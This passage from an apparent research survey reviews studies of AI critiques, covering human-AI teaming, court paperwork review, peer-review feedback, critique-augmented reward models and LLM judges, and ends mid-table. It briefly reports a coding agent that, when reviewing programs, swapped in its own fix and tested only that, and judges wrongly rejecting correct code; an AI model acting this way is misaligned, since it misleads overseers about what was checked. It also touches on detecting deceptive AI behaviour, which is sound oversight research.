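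Dividing the questions between people and the model by confidence did little to improve accuracy here. On 952 test questions, the model alone scored 68.9% and the best division scored 69.3%, a difference much too small for the study to detect reliably. Using people's answers could have helped on only the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the model got wrong, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

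The researchers also tested two kinds of help on questions where the model had low confidence. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. The 5.3-point rise on questions the model had answered wrongly was not statistically significant.

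Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used so far, because people did no worse when the model was wrong than they would have done alone. If anything, they did a little better, possibly because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Most of the benefit came from people adopting correct answers, and there is no clear evidence that they became better at catching the model's mistakes. The researchers also noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

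These suggestions were not critiques either, because they gave people candidate answers and reasons for them but no explanation of what was wrong with an answer. People who saw two wrong suggestions were therefore given no reason to doubt them.

For the second kind of help, the model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them and reported its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This help did not produce the same gap between questions the model had got right and those it had got wrong. The paper attributes the difference to people not seeing the model's answers, but its description of the method says they saw proposed answers.

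Subtasks raised accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. People probably contributed little to the second gain, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks for those texts. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on difficult science questions. These figures are rough, since the 122 questions came from eight collections and some contributed only a handful.

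Splitting the task did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A critic could similarly check every detail of an answer but miss what the evaluator needs to know.

### Reviewing court cases

A study of court paperwork had better results. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant a default judgment to the other side, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this check and tested it in a randomized trial with 66 law students.

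The students reviewed debt collection cases from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes for each. For every requirement, the assistant gave a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations that students could view in the original documents. Students with this help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average, and about a quarter faster. The correct answers were those given by a majority of three trained research assistants.

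| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
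| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did better than students alone or the assistant alone. But their lead over the assistant was only one to three points, and the researchers did not show that it was statistically significant. Two requirements had no defects, so their figures measure only how often reviewers raised false alarms.

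Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound cases. For minor errors, the share of sound cases they accepted rose from 69% to 82%, while the share of defective cases they rejected rose only from 86% to 89%. Critiques of summaries, by contrast, made raters harsher. The assistant could correct an overly strict student by showing proof that a requirement had been met, which a critic that only reports flaws cannot do.

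The last row of the table shows how finding more defects can leave accuracy almost unchanged. With the assistant, students caught 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11, but they also raised about 18 false alarms instead of 13 (calculated from the published precision and recall). In total, they made about 19 mistakes in 204 reviews, compared with about 20 without the assistant. For a court, catching the extra defects may well be worth the false alarms, since a missed defect can mean that somebody pays money they do not owe.

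One likely reason verdicts and explanations worked here, when they brought no overall gain in fact-checking, is that the court assistant was right much more often. It was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while Jain and colleagues tested theirs on sentences where it was right only 60.5% of the time. In their experiment, the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, a model that was right 90% of the time would raise overall accuracy by about 12 points instead of two or three.

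Worledge and colleagues found some over-reliance, but it affected few cases, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They could check a quotation against the case file, which contained all the evidence they needed. We can't tell how much the quotations contributed, because every student who had help saw them together with a verdict and an explanation.

The students were new to this work, while court staff often have months of experience. Staff also have less time, about four minutes per case. Either difference could change how much the assistant helps.

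### Feedback for peer reviewers

The largest experiment was on scientific peer review. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. They selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive automatic feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback.

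The system critiqued the reviews rather than looking for new flaws in the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed out passages that might already answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim as making reviews more informative, clear and actionable.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. On average, all reviews selected for feedback grew by 14 words more than those in the control group, while the ones reviewers updated after feedback grew by about 80 words.

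Besides measuring length, the trial had two AI researchers compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 reviews were by reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to feedback in general. The researchers also judged how clear, specific and useful the reviews were to authors, and a review can be all of these and still reach the wrong conclusion about the paper.

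Thakkar and colleagues' trial did not measure whether reviewers judged the papers more accurately. They found no significant difference in how much scores changed on average, or in acceptance rates, which were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others. Even a large difference would not have shown better judgement, because nobody had established which papers deserved acceptance.

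Feedback that pointed out a misunderstanding was the most likely to correct a judgement. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to give results for one version, and the reviewer asked about a newer version instead. Such feedback was rare because the researchers had told the system to point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.

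Reviewers' accounts also suggest that they mostly changed their wording. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback. Of the 19 who described their edits, nine added material such as explanations or examples, and six made their wording clearer. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions". More than half of those surveyed had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so the sample probably leans towards people who found the feedback useful. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes.

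## Do reward models score better when they read a critique first?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that make fast decisions, describes the standard design of a scalar reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a score. These models have between 350 million and 70 billion parameters.

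A reward model with a scoring layer has to detect everything that matters in one pass through the text. If a mathematical argument goes wrong at the third step, the model can't write out the step to check it. In 2024, three research groups gave the scoring layer a critique along with the answer. All three reported better scores, but later comparisons by other groups found smaller gains or none.

### Adding another model's critique

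The simplest method comes from Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They took 5,000 preference pairs from conversations with a chatbot and had another language model write a one-paragraph critique of each answer. The model critiqued each answer separately, without being told which one the rater had preferred. They then appended each critique to its answer and trained an otherwise ordinary scalar reward model on the combined text.

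The loss is almost the same as before:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer + its critique) − r(rejected answer + its critique) − m).

The margin m is larger when the rater strongly preferred the chosen answer, which pushes the model to separate such pairs further. In this dataset, raters marked 86.6% of the chosen answers as only slightly better.

In the earlier example, the rewards were 1.2 and 0.4, a difference of 0.8, and the loss was 0.37. Suppose the critique of the rejected answer points out a division by zero, and the model now gives rewards of 1.7 and −0.3. The difference grows to 2.0 and the loss falls to 0.13 (leaving out m). If the critic had praised the rejected answer instead, the difference might have shrunk to 0.2, which would raise the loss to 0.60.

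Training a reward model strengthens whatever patterns in the text predict the label, regardless of whether the critique is true. The model can learn to recognize the sentence "this divides by zero" more easily than the error itself, but the sentence is useful only if the critic writes such sentences more often about bad answers than about good ones.

The reward model also needs critiques after training, because it has learned to score answers that come with them. Ye and colleagues therefore had the same critic write critiques for the test answers too.

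The experiments covered six critics and three starting models. Two of the starting models, Llama 2 7B and Command 35B, had only been pretrained. The third, Command R, was a version of Command 35B that its developer, Cohere, had already trained further, including on many preference pairs. For three of the critics, the table gives the reward models' average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories, calculated from the published results.

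| Critiques written by | Starting from Llama 2 7B | Starting from Command 35B | Starting from Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped the two weaker starting models most, by about 8 and 11 points. (The paper's text gives larger increases, of 16 and 14 points, which don't follow from its table.) Critiques from the small Llama 2 7B Chat made the Llama 2 reward model worse.

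Command R mostly did better without critiques. The researchers tried critiques from six critics on five tests, and 26 of the 30 scores were lower than the model's scores without critiques. The four higher scores were all on Chat Hard, a RewardBench category of trick questions in which the worse answer often looks more attractive. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy there from 73.9% to 82.5%.

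The gains for the weaker models look less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would get 50% of the pairs right. By that standard, the plain Llama 2 model had learned almost nothing useful. In the Chat category, which tests ordinary conversation, it picked the better answer only 20% of the time. Accuracy in this category rose to 91% when the researchers trained on 10,000 pairs.

The critiques also differed a great deal. One answer listed uses for a paperclip. Command R+ described the suggestions as creative, while Llama 2 70B Chat described them as lacking creativity. GPT-4 Turbo listed uses that the answer had missed, such as ejecting a SIM card from a phone.

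Ye and colleagues measured the other five critics with Sun and colleagues' method, using GPT-4's critiques as the reference. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lowest precision (63%) and recall (55%). Command R+ had the highest precision (77%), but its recall (61%) was lower than Mixtral's (66%). Command R+ helped both weaker starting models more than Mixtral did, so precision may matter more than recall here, though five critics are too few to be sure. In an early trial, a small set of human-written critiques worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

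### Is one critique worth 40 labels?

Ye and colleagues conclude that a preference pair with high-quality critiques can be as valuable as 40 ordinary pairs. They trained plain reward models, starting from Command 35B, on up to 200,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did better than a plain one trained on 200,000, which is 40 times as many.

The same calculation gives a ratio of about 18 for critiques from Command R+, which matched roughly 90,000 plain pairs, and about 12 for critiques from Command R and Llama 2 70B Chat, which matched about 62,000.

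These ratios depend on how quickly the plain model is improving. If its accuracy is rising slowly, even a small lead corresponds to a huge number of extra pairs.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote critiques of the test answers. Training on the 5,000 pairs partly taught the reward model to use GPT-4 Turbo's assessments, which the plain model never received. A developer who adopts the method saves on human labels but has to pay for a critique of every answer the reward model scores afterwards, which can be an enormous number in reinforcement learning.

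The advantage of ordinary critiques also shrinks as the number of labelled pairs grows. Critiques from Command R+ clearly helped reward models trained on 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, but at about 200,000 pairs, models with and without critiques had similar average accuracy. Critiques still helped on Chat Hard. The researchers did not train on larger sets with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, so the advantage of those critiques might shrink too.

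For comparison, the paper mentions that Meta used a million preference pairs to train Llama 2's reward model. The method therefore seems most useful to someone who has few labels, a weak starting model and access to a much better critic.

### Critique-out-Loud

A reward model that depends on a separate critic is awkward to use. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to write critiques and score answers. It keeps the layer that writes text and gains a second layer that outputs a score. The model first critiques an answer, then scores the prompt, answer and critique together.

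The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each prompt. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, chose the better answer and wrote a critique of each one. Training then had three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate the larger model's critiques.
2. It writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the larger model's critiques in the training data.
3. The researchers add the scoring layer and train the whole model on its own critiques.

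The last step uses a joint loss:

joint loss = scoring loss + λ × writing loss.

The scoring loss is the one Ye and colleagues used, without the margin. The writing loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each successive word of the critique. Including it keeps the model from losing its ability to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight λ balances the two losses, and the best values the researchers found were 1.25 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.75 for one with 70 billion.

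In every RewardBench category, the new models were more accurate than plain reward models trained on the same pairs. The average gain was 4.65 percentage points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger one. On ordinary chat and on safety, the smaller model with critiques scored higher than the larger one without them.

The gains were much smaller when the researchers used the reward models for Best-of-N, which means picking the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct generated up to 16 answers to each of 500 difficult prompts from the ArenaHard test, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct compared each selected answer with one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. With 16 answers to choose from, critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 percentage points for the smaller reward model and 0.89 for the larger one, or about nine and four extra wins per 500 prompts.

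One likely reason is that choosing a better answer often doesn't change the result. All 16 answers came from a fairly small model, and on many prompts even the best would lose to the 70B model's answer. The two reward models may also have often picked the same answer.

Ankner and colleagues tested skipping the second step, so that the scoring layer learned from the larger model's critiques but later had to use its own model's critiques. RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller reward model and 3.03 for the larger one. In the test with 16 answers, their win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, respectively.

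These losses cancel most of the benefit. Subtracting them from the gains leaves the smaller model about one point below the plain reward model on RewardBench, while the larger model keeps some of its gain. Both models fall below the plain reward model in choosing among 16 answers.

The scoring layer probably relies on the smaller model's critiques as if they were as accurate as the larger model's. Suppose that in training, the larger model writes "the final result is wrong" only about wrong answers. The scoring layer learns to give a low score whenever that phrase appears. If the smaller model then writes the phrase about many correct answers, those answers will score too low. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same critic in training and testing.

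### Learning from its own critiques

The best results in both studies relied on critiques from a stronger model, which a developer who already has the strongest model can't get. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, both to write the critiques and as the starting point for the reward model. They describe this method, Critic-RM, in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, first released in November 2024.

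The model first writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers average the scores and keep a preference pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average. They use these scores only to filter the pairs, and the finished reward model produces its own scores.

The model then improves the remaining critiques. It either summarizes the ten critiques of an answer, which makes one-off mistakes more likely to drop out, or rates each critique and keeps the best two.

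Writing and scoring need different amounts of training. The model learns to write better critiques by going over varied examples more than once, but it tends to overfit if it practises scoring for that long. Yu and colleagues deal with this by changing the weights during training:

loss = λ × writing loss + (1 − λ) × scoring loss.

During the first pass through the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ falls steadily to 0.1, and training gradually shifts mostly to scoring.

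Yu and colleagues also trained a plain reward model and their own versions of the two earlier methods, all from the same starting model and preference pairs, so their RewardBench results are a better guide to the differences between the methods than the figures in the original papers.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
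| Ye and colleagues' method | 97.6% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, best-rated critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

The paper reports that Critic-RM improves on the plain model by 3.7% to 4.7%. These are relative increases in accuracy, equivalent to 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points.

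More than half of the gain comes from safety questions, or over three quarters for the version with summarized critiques. The instructions for writing critiques may explain part of this. Those for safety questions included the criterion that a good answer should refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones, and mathematics, code and general chat had separate instructions. A plain reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the model criteria, which a developer could also do without asking for a critique.

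Critic-RM also did better on questions from other sources. On CrossEval, a set of tests that often combine skills such as coding and reasoning, the plain model was 70.1% accurate, and the two versions of Critic-RM were 73.0% and 74.7% accurate. The gains were about one to three points on two other sets, one of answers to open-ended questions and one of replies on Reddit. Both versions also picked better answers than the plain model when choosing among 16.

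Removing the filter made the results clearly worse, particularly on Chat Hard. Results also got worse without the summarizing or rating step, when λ was kept constant, or when the model learned to score before it learned to write critiques. Two passes through the data worked better than one, but a third didn't help.

The filter may also discard some of the most useful pairs. When the model's critiques favour the answer that people rejected, the label may be a mistake, and dropping the pair removes the error. But people may instead have noticed a flaw that the model can't detect, and the model can't learn from that pair if the filter drops it.

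One small experiment suggests that critiques make reward models rely less on superficial features. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, people wrote most of the better answers and GPT-4 wrote the worse ones. The two sets format the final result differently, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the format. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the worse answers in the format of the better ones, the accuracy of the reward model without critiques fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost 0.7 and 0.4 points.

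### Results from other groups

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Critique-out-Loud beat the plain model by 1.2 points, far less than the 5.84 that Ankner and colleagues had reported for a model of the same size. The difference may be due to the starting models, since Ankner and colleagues used one with only basic pretraining, while Yu and colleagues used one that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with Command R.

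Two other groups found no overall benefit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek built their own version of Critique-out-Loud for *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It averaged 68.7% over four test sets, compared with 68.6% for a plain reward model.

Despite this near-tie, critiques had large effects in both directions. They raised accuracy from 57.9% to 63.4% on the RMB test set, but lowered it from 66.7% to 62.4% on questions with verifiable answers. The drop is surprising because Ye and colleagues had found that critiques helped most with reasoning and trick questions.

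*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reward models that handle images as well as text, using about 200,000 preference pairs. The plain reward model averaged 64.5% on one benchmark and 75.6% on another, while a model that wrote a critique before scoring averaged 63.9% and 62.8%. Critiques raised accuracy on questions about safety and bias from 42.9% to 78.5% but lowered it in mathematics.

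The test by Zhang and colleagues may put critiques at a disadvantage because it uses the training method from *MM-RLHF* (2025). In that method, the scoring layer learns from reference critiques rather than the model's own, an arrangement that gave Ankner and colleagues much worse results. The reference critiques in *MM-RLHF* began as short comments by people. Training on these directly brought no significant improvement, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them. Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write the critiques from scratch. Their results were slightly below those of *MM-RLHF*, which they attribute to the weaker critiques.

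The next table brings together the comparisons in which both reward models had the same starting model and preference pairs.

| Comparison by | Method | Tested on | Change from plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues, 8B | Critique-out-Loud | RewardBench | +4.65 points |
| Ankner and colleagues, 70B | Critique-out-Loud | RewardBench | +5.84 |
| Yu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues' method | RewardBench | +0.9 |
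| Yu and colleagues | Critique-out-Loud | RewardBench | +1.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | Critic-RM | RewardBench | +3.2 and +4.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Critique-out-Loud | Four test sets | +0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | *MM-RLHF* | Two image-and-text benchmarks | −0.6 and −12.8 |

The largest gains, of four points or more, come from researchers testing their own methods, and no one else has confirmed them yet. They may still be accurate, since inventors usually know best how to train their own models.

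### What produces the gain?

A critique from a stronger model contains some of that model's knowledge, so the reward model may improve because it is copying a better judge. In that case, the developer could have asked the stronger model for a verdict instead. This is the distillation objection, named after the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Ye and colleagues tried to find out whether the reward models were only copying Command R+'s opinions by having Command R+ rate the test answers itself, from 0 to 10. They reasoned that a reward model that only copied those opinions could not beat Command R+. Command R+ scored 27.7% on Chat Hard and 6.7% on Reasoning, far below the reward models that read its critiques.

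However, the researchers counted a tie as a mistake, and Command R+ often gave both answers the same score. Its 6.7% result, where guessing would give 50%, therefore reflects the scoring rule more than its ability to tell which answer was better. When it wrote a critique before scoring, it gave fewer ties and reached 36.9% on Reasoning. It would have been fairer to have Command R+ pick the better answer in each pair, and then train a plain reward model on its choices.

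The objection is stronger against Critique-out-Loud because Llama 3.1 405B Instruct labelled the preference pairs, wrote the critiques for the first step of training, and judged the final answers on ArenaHard. The labels can't explain the gain, because the reward model without critiques was trained on the same ones. But the Critique-out-Loud model was also trained on Llama's critiques, which may have taught it more about which answers Llama rates highly. If Llama favors long, well-organized answers, for example, a reward model that has learned this will win more often on ArenaHard, whether or not people would agree.

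The RewardBench result avoids part of this problem because its labels did not come from the 405B model. But there is still no comparison with a plain reward model that first learns to imitate the larger model's critiques and then scores answers without writing any. If that model did equally well, the benefit would come from training on critiques rather than from reading one before scoring.

Critic-RM gives the best evidence that copying is not the whole explanation, because the only critiques the model learned from were its own. According to RewardBench's public ranking, the same Llama model reaches 84.0% when prompted to act as a judge without further training. The plain reward model reaches 86.4%, and Critic-RM reaches up to 90.5%. Training a plain reward model may leave some of the model's ability to judge unused, and writing a critique may restore it. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest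 that models that write out their verdicts do well on safety and code by drawing on existing knowledge, and that a plain reward model could catch up with more training data on these subjects.

A model's own critiques are not enough by themselves to improve accuracy, though. When Ye and colleagues had Command R write critiques for a reward model that also started from Command R, average accuracy fell from 69.5% to 65.8%. They did not filter the critiques, and they trained the reward model on far fewer preference pairs than Command R had already seen.

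It's also possible that the critique helps only by giving the model more computation before it scores. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it reads or writes, so a 200-word critique adds a lot. The results count against the simplest version of this idea. Llama 2 7B Chat's critiques also added text, but they made the weakest reward model worse. The large losses when Ankner and colleagues trained on the wrong critiques also show that the scoring layer uses the critique's content.

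Sampling more critiques and averaging the scores adds little. Ankner and colleagues tried up to 16 critiques per answer and saw gains of at most 0.70 points, only on reasoning questions. Those gains came from questions with very short solutions, and averaging did not help when choosing among several answers. In tests by Yu and colleagues, averaging the scores from 32 critiques added 0.5 to 0.9 points.

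Liu and colleagues gained 0.3 points from eight critiques, and found that the score hardly changed even when the critique changed a lot. The critiques may have differed in wording but agreed on the verdict, or the scoring layer may have relied mostly on the answer. In one of Ankner and colleagues' own examples, the critique endorses a wrong answer and the scores still rank the pair correctly. (Liu and colleagues' main proposal, a generative reward model trained by reinforcement learning, gained more from repeated sampling.)

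A direct way to test whether the critique's content or the extra computation improves accuracy would be to attach critiques of the same length written for other answers. If accuracy fell, the content would be responsible. None of the three groups that developed the original methods reports such a test.

They also do not compare reward models that use equal amounts of computation. A developer could spend the computation needed for 16 critiques on more candidate answers or a larger plain reward model instead. None of the three groups used its reward models for reinforcement learning, where writing critiques would require the most computation. Zhang and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but with a plain reward model, partly because it was simpler and took less computation to run.

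## Do LLM judges decide better when they write or read a critique?

A judge model can give a verdict without a critique, write its own critique first, or read another model's critique first. Results for one set-up are weak evidence about the others. A judge's own critique can draw only on information the judge already has, while another model's critique may introduce new information or new mistakes.

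The reward models in the last section had a separate layer for scores, whereas a judge model writes its verdict as ordinary text. Each word can depend only on the words before it. A critique can therefore change the verdict only if it comes first, but many prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation.

### Explanations and fixes in code review

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs, each with a description of what it should do. Each program came in a correct version and a buggy one. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the description. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On average, the models wrongly rejected 41.9% of the correct programs under the shortest prompt and 60.7% under the longest.

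Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and added Java programs. The new models made far fewer mistakes, but they still rejected more correct programs when asked to write more. They rejected 10.6% when asked for only a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. They caught hardly any more bugs, accepting 1.0% of the buggy programs when asked for only a verdict and 0.8% when asked for all three.

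Even these figures overstate the harm, because some of the programs labelled correct had bugs. For one of the three original collections, the published code defined tests but never ran them. Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger tests, then searched for inputs that made the remaining ones fail and found 79 more with defects. With the labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs under the shortest prompt and 5.9% under the longest. Both figures may be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on programs the models had rejected. If 10% of programs are buggy, the models would make about 3.4 mistakes per 100 reviews under the shortest prompt and 5.4 under the longest.

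Both experiments show that merely asking for an explanation can change the verdict, even though these prompts ask for the verdict first. A request for a fix may imply that something needs fixing. Some newer models also reason privately before they answer, and a longer prompt may change that reasoning. Because the verdict comes first, neither experiment shows what happens when a judge writes a critique and then decides.

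Stronger models were less affected. The longest prompt raised wrong rejections by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model from the same company. For two Qwen models, the increases were 8.3 points for the weaker and 2.1 for the stronger. (These comparisons use the labels from before the final corrections.)

A developer may still prefer the longer review. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, according to other models that checked them, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. The developer can also use the fix to test the complaint. Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs the original and corrected programs on the same inputs. It reverses the rejection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's test, the filter cut wrong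 rejections of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%.

A reviewer that can run code may still misjudge a program if it runs a different one. Farrag also gave the longest prompt to a coding agent that could run commands, and it rejected 18.2% of the correct programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

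### Writing an explanation before the verdict

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o and three smaller models to judge answers either directly or after writing a brief explanation.

They also used the probabilities that a judge model assigns to every possible score just before it writes one. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate an average score. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The written scores would tie at 7, the most likely score for both, but the averages are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, which favour A.

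Writing an explanation first tends to remove this information. Once the model has written that an answer is good but lacks detail, it may put almost all the probability on a score of 7. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers averaged over the probabilities.

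| Judge | Scoring each answer, no explanation | Scoring each answer, explanation first | Choosing between two, no explanation | Choosing between two, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Explanations made all four judges less accurate when they scored answers separately. Explanations did help the three smaller models choose between two answers, and Prometheus 2 did no better than guessing at this task without them. But each of the smaller models was more accurate still when it scored the answers separately with no explanation. GPT-4o did better with explanations in one result, on a test set of conversations called MT-Bench, where it chose the better answer 87.3% of the time after an explanation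 and 85.9% without one.

How much accuracy judges lose by writing an explanation depends on how the developer derives the score. When judges scored RewardBench answers separately, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points if the developer averaged over the possible scores, but by 1.4 points if the developer took the single most likely score. With the most likely score, GPT-4o did slightly worse without an explanation.

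An explanation may be more useful if it gives the judge something to check the answers against. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o picked the better answer 50.9% of the time when it gave only a verdict, and 56.6% of the time with a different prompt that told it to write its own answer and then analyse both candidates.

### Averaging over several explanations

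The experiment by Wang, Zhang and Choi compares all the scores a judge might have given with the scores that follow a single explanation. A different explanation might have led to a different score, so a judge can recover some of the spread in scores that is lost with a single explanation by writing several and averaging their scores.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested a judge on RewardBench 2, where each question comes with four answers. The judge wrote a short explanation of each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. Its verdict counted as correct only if the right answer scored higher than the other three.

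As a judge with its private reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 was 71.7% accurate. Adding one sentence of criteria for the type of question raised accuracy to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer without that sentence raised it to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. Showing the judge an answer that had already been scored raised accuracy by one or two points when it scored each answer once, but by almost nothing when eight scores were averaged.

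Averaging helped partly by breaking ties. With one score per answer, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, which counted as a mistake, and averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5%. Breaking ties at random would also have got some of those questions right, so not all of the gain reflects better judgement.

The criteria helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2% when the researchers prompted the judge to focus on whether the steps and final answer were correct. The researchers already knew each question's type, which a developer would have to work out.

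Every judge in this study wrote an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. Eight explanations might be better than one because the judge notices something different each time, or the judge might have done just as well by skipping the explanation and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

### DeepSeek-GRM

Better instructions may not be enough if the model doesn't know what to write. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles (criteria for the question at hand) before scoring the answers. Its accuracy on Chat Hard barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. A developer could not use that filter on new questions, because it requires knowing the right verdict. But the gain suggested that a model trained to write better principles might judge better.

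DeepSeek-GRM, the generative reward model they then built, works in a fixed order. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes principles, critiques each answer in the light of those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. Training has two stages:

1. The model makes several attempts at each question. The researchers discard attempts that give the wrong verdict, along with questions on which every attempt is right, and train the model on the rest. For some examples, they reveal the better answer in advance.
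2. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward of 1 if its scores put the better answer first and −1 otherwise.

The second stage checks only the scores, so it can reward a poor critique that happens to end in the right verdict.

To judge more reliably, the model can repeat the process up to 32 times and add up the scores. Each run may produce different principles, and the researchers shuffle the answers to reduce the effect of their order. They also trained a scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict from each run's principles and critiques whether its verdict was right. Only the half of the runs that this model rates highest then count toward the total.

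The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with two scalar models that Liu and colleagues trained from the same starting model, Gemma 2 27B, on all the compatible data. One scores each answer separately, and the other, PairRM, compares answers in pairs. One part of the PPE test set is based on human preferences and another on questions with verifiable answers.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, verifiable | RMB | Average |
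|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, separate scores | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Scalar, PairRM | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
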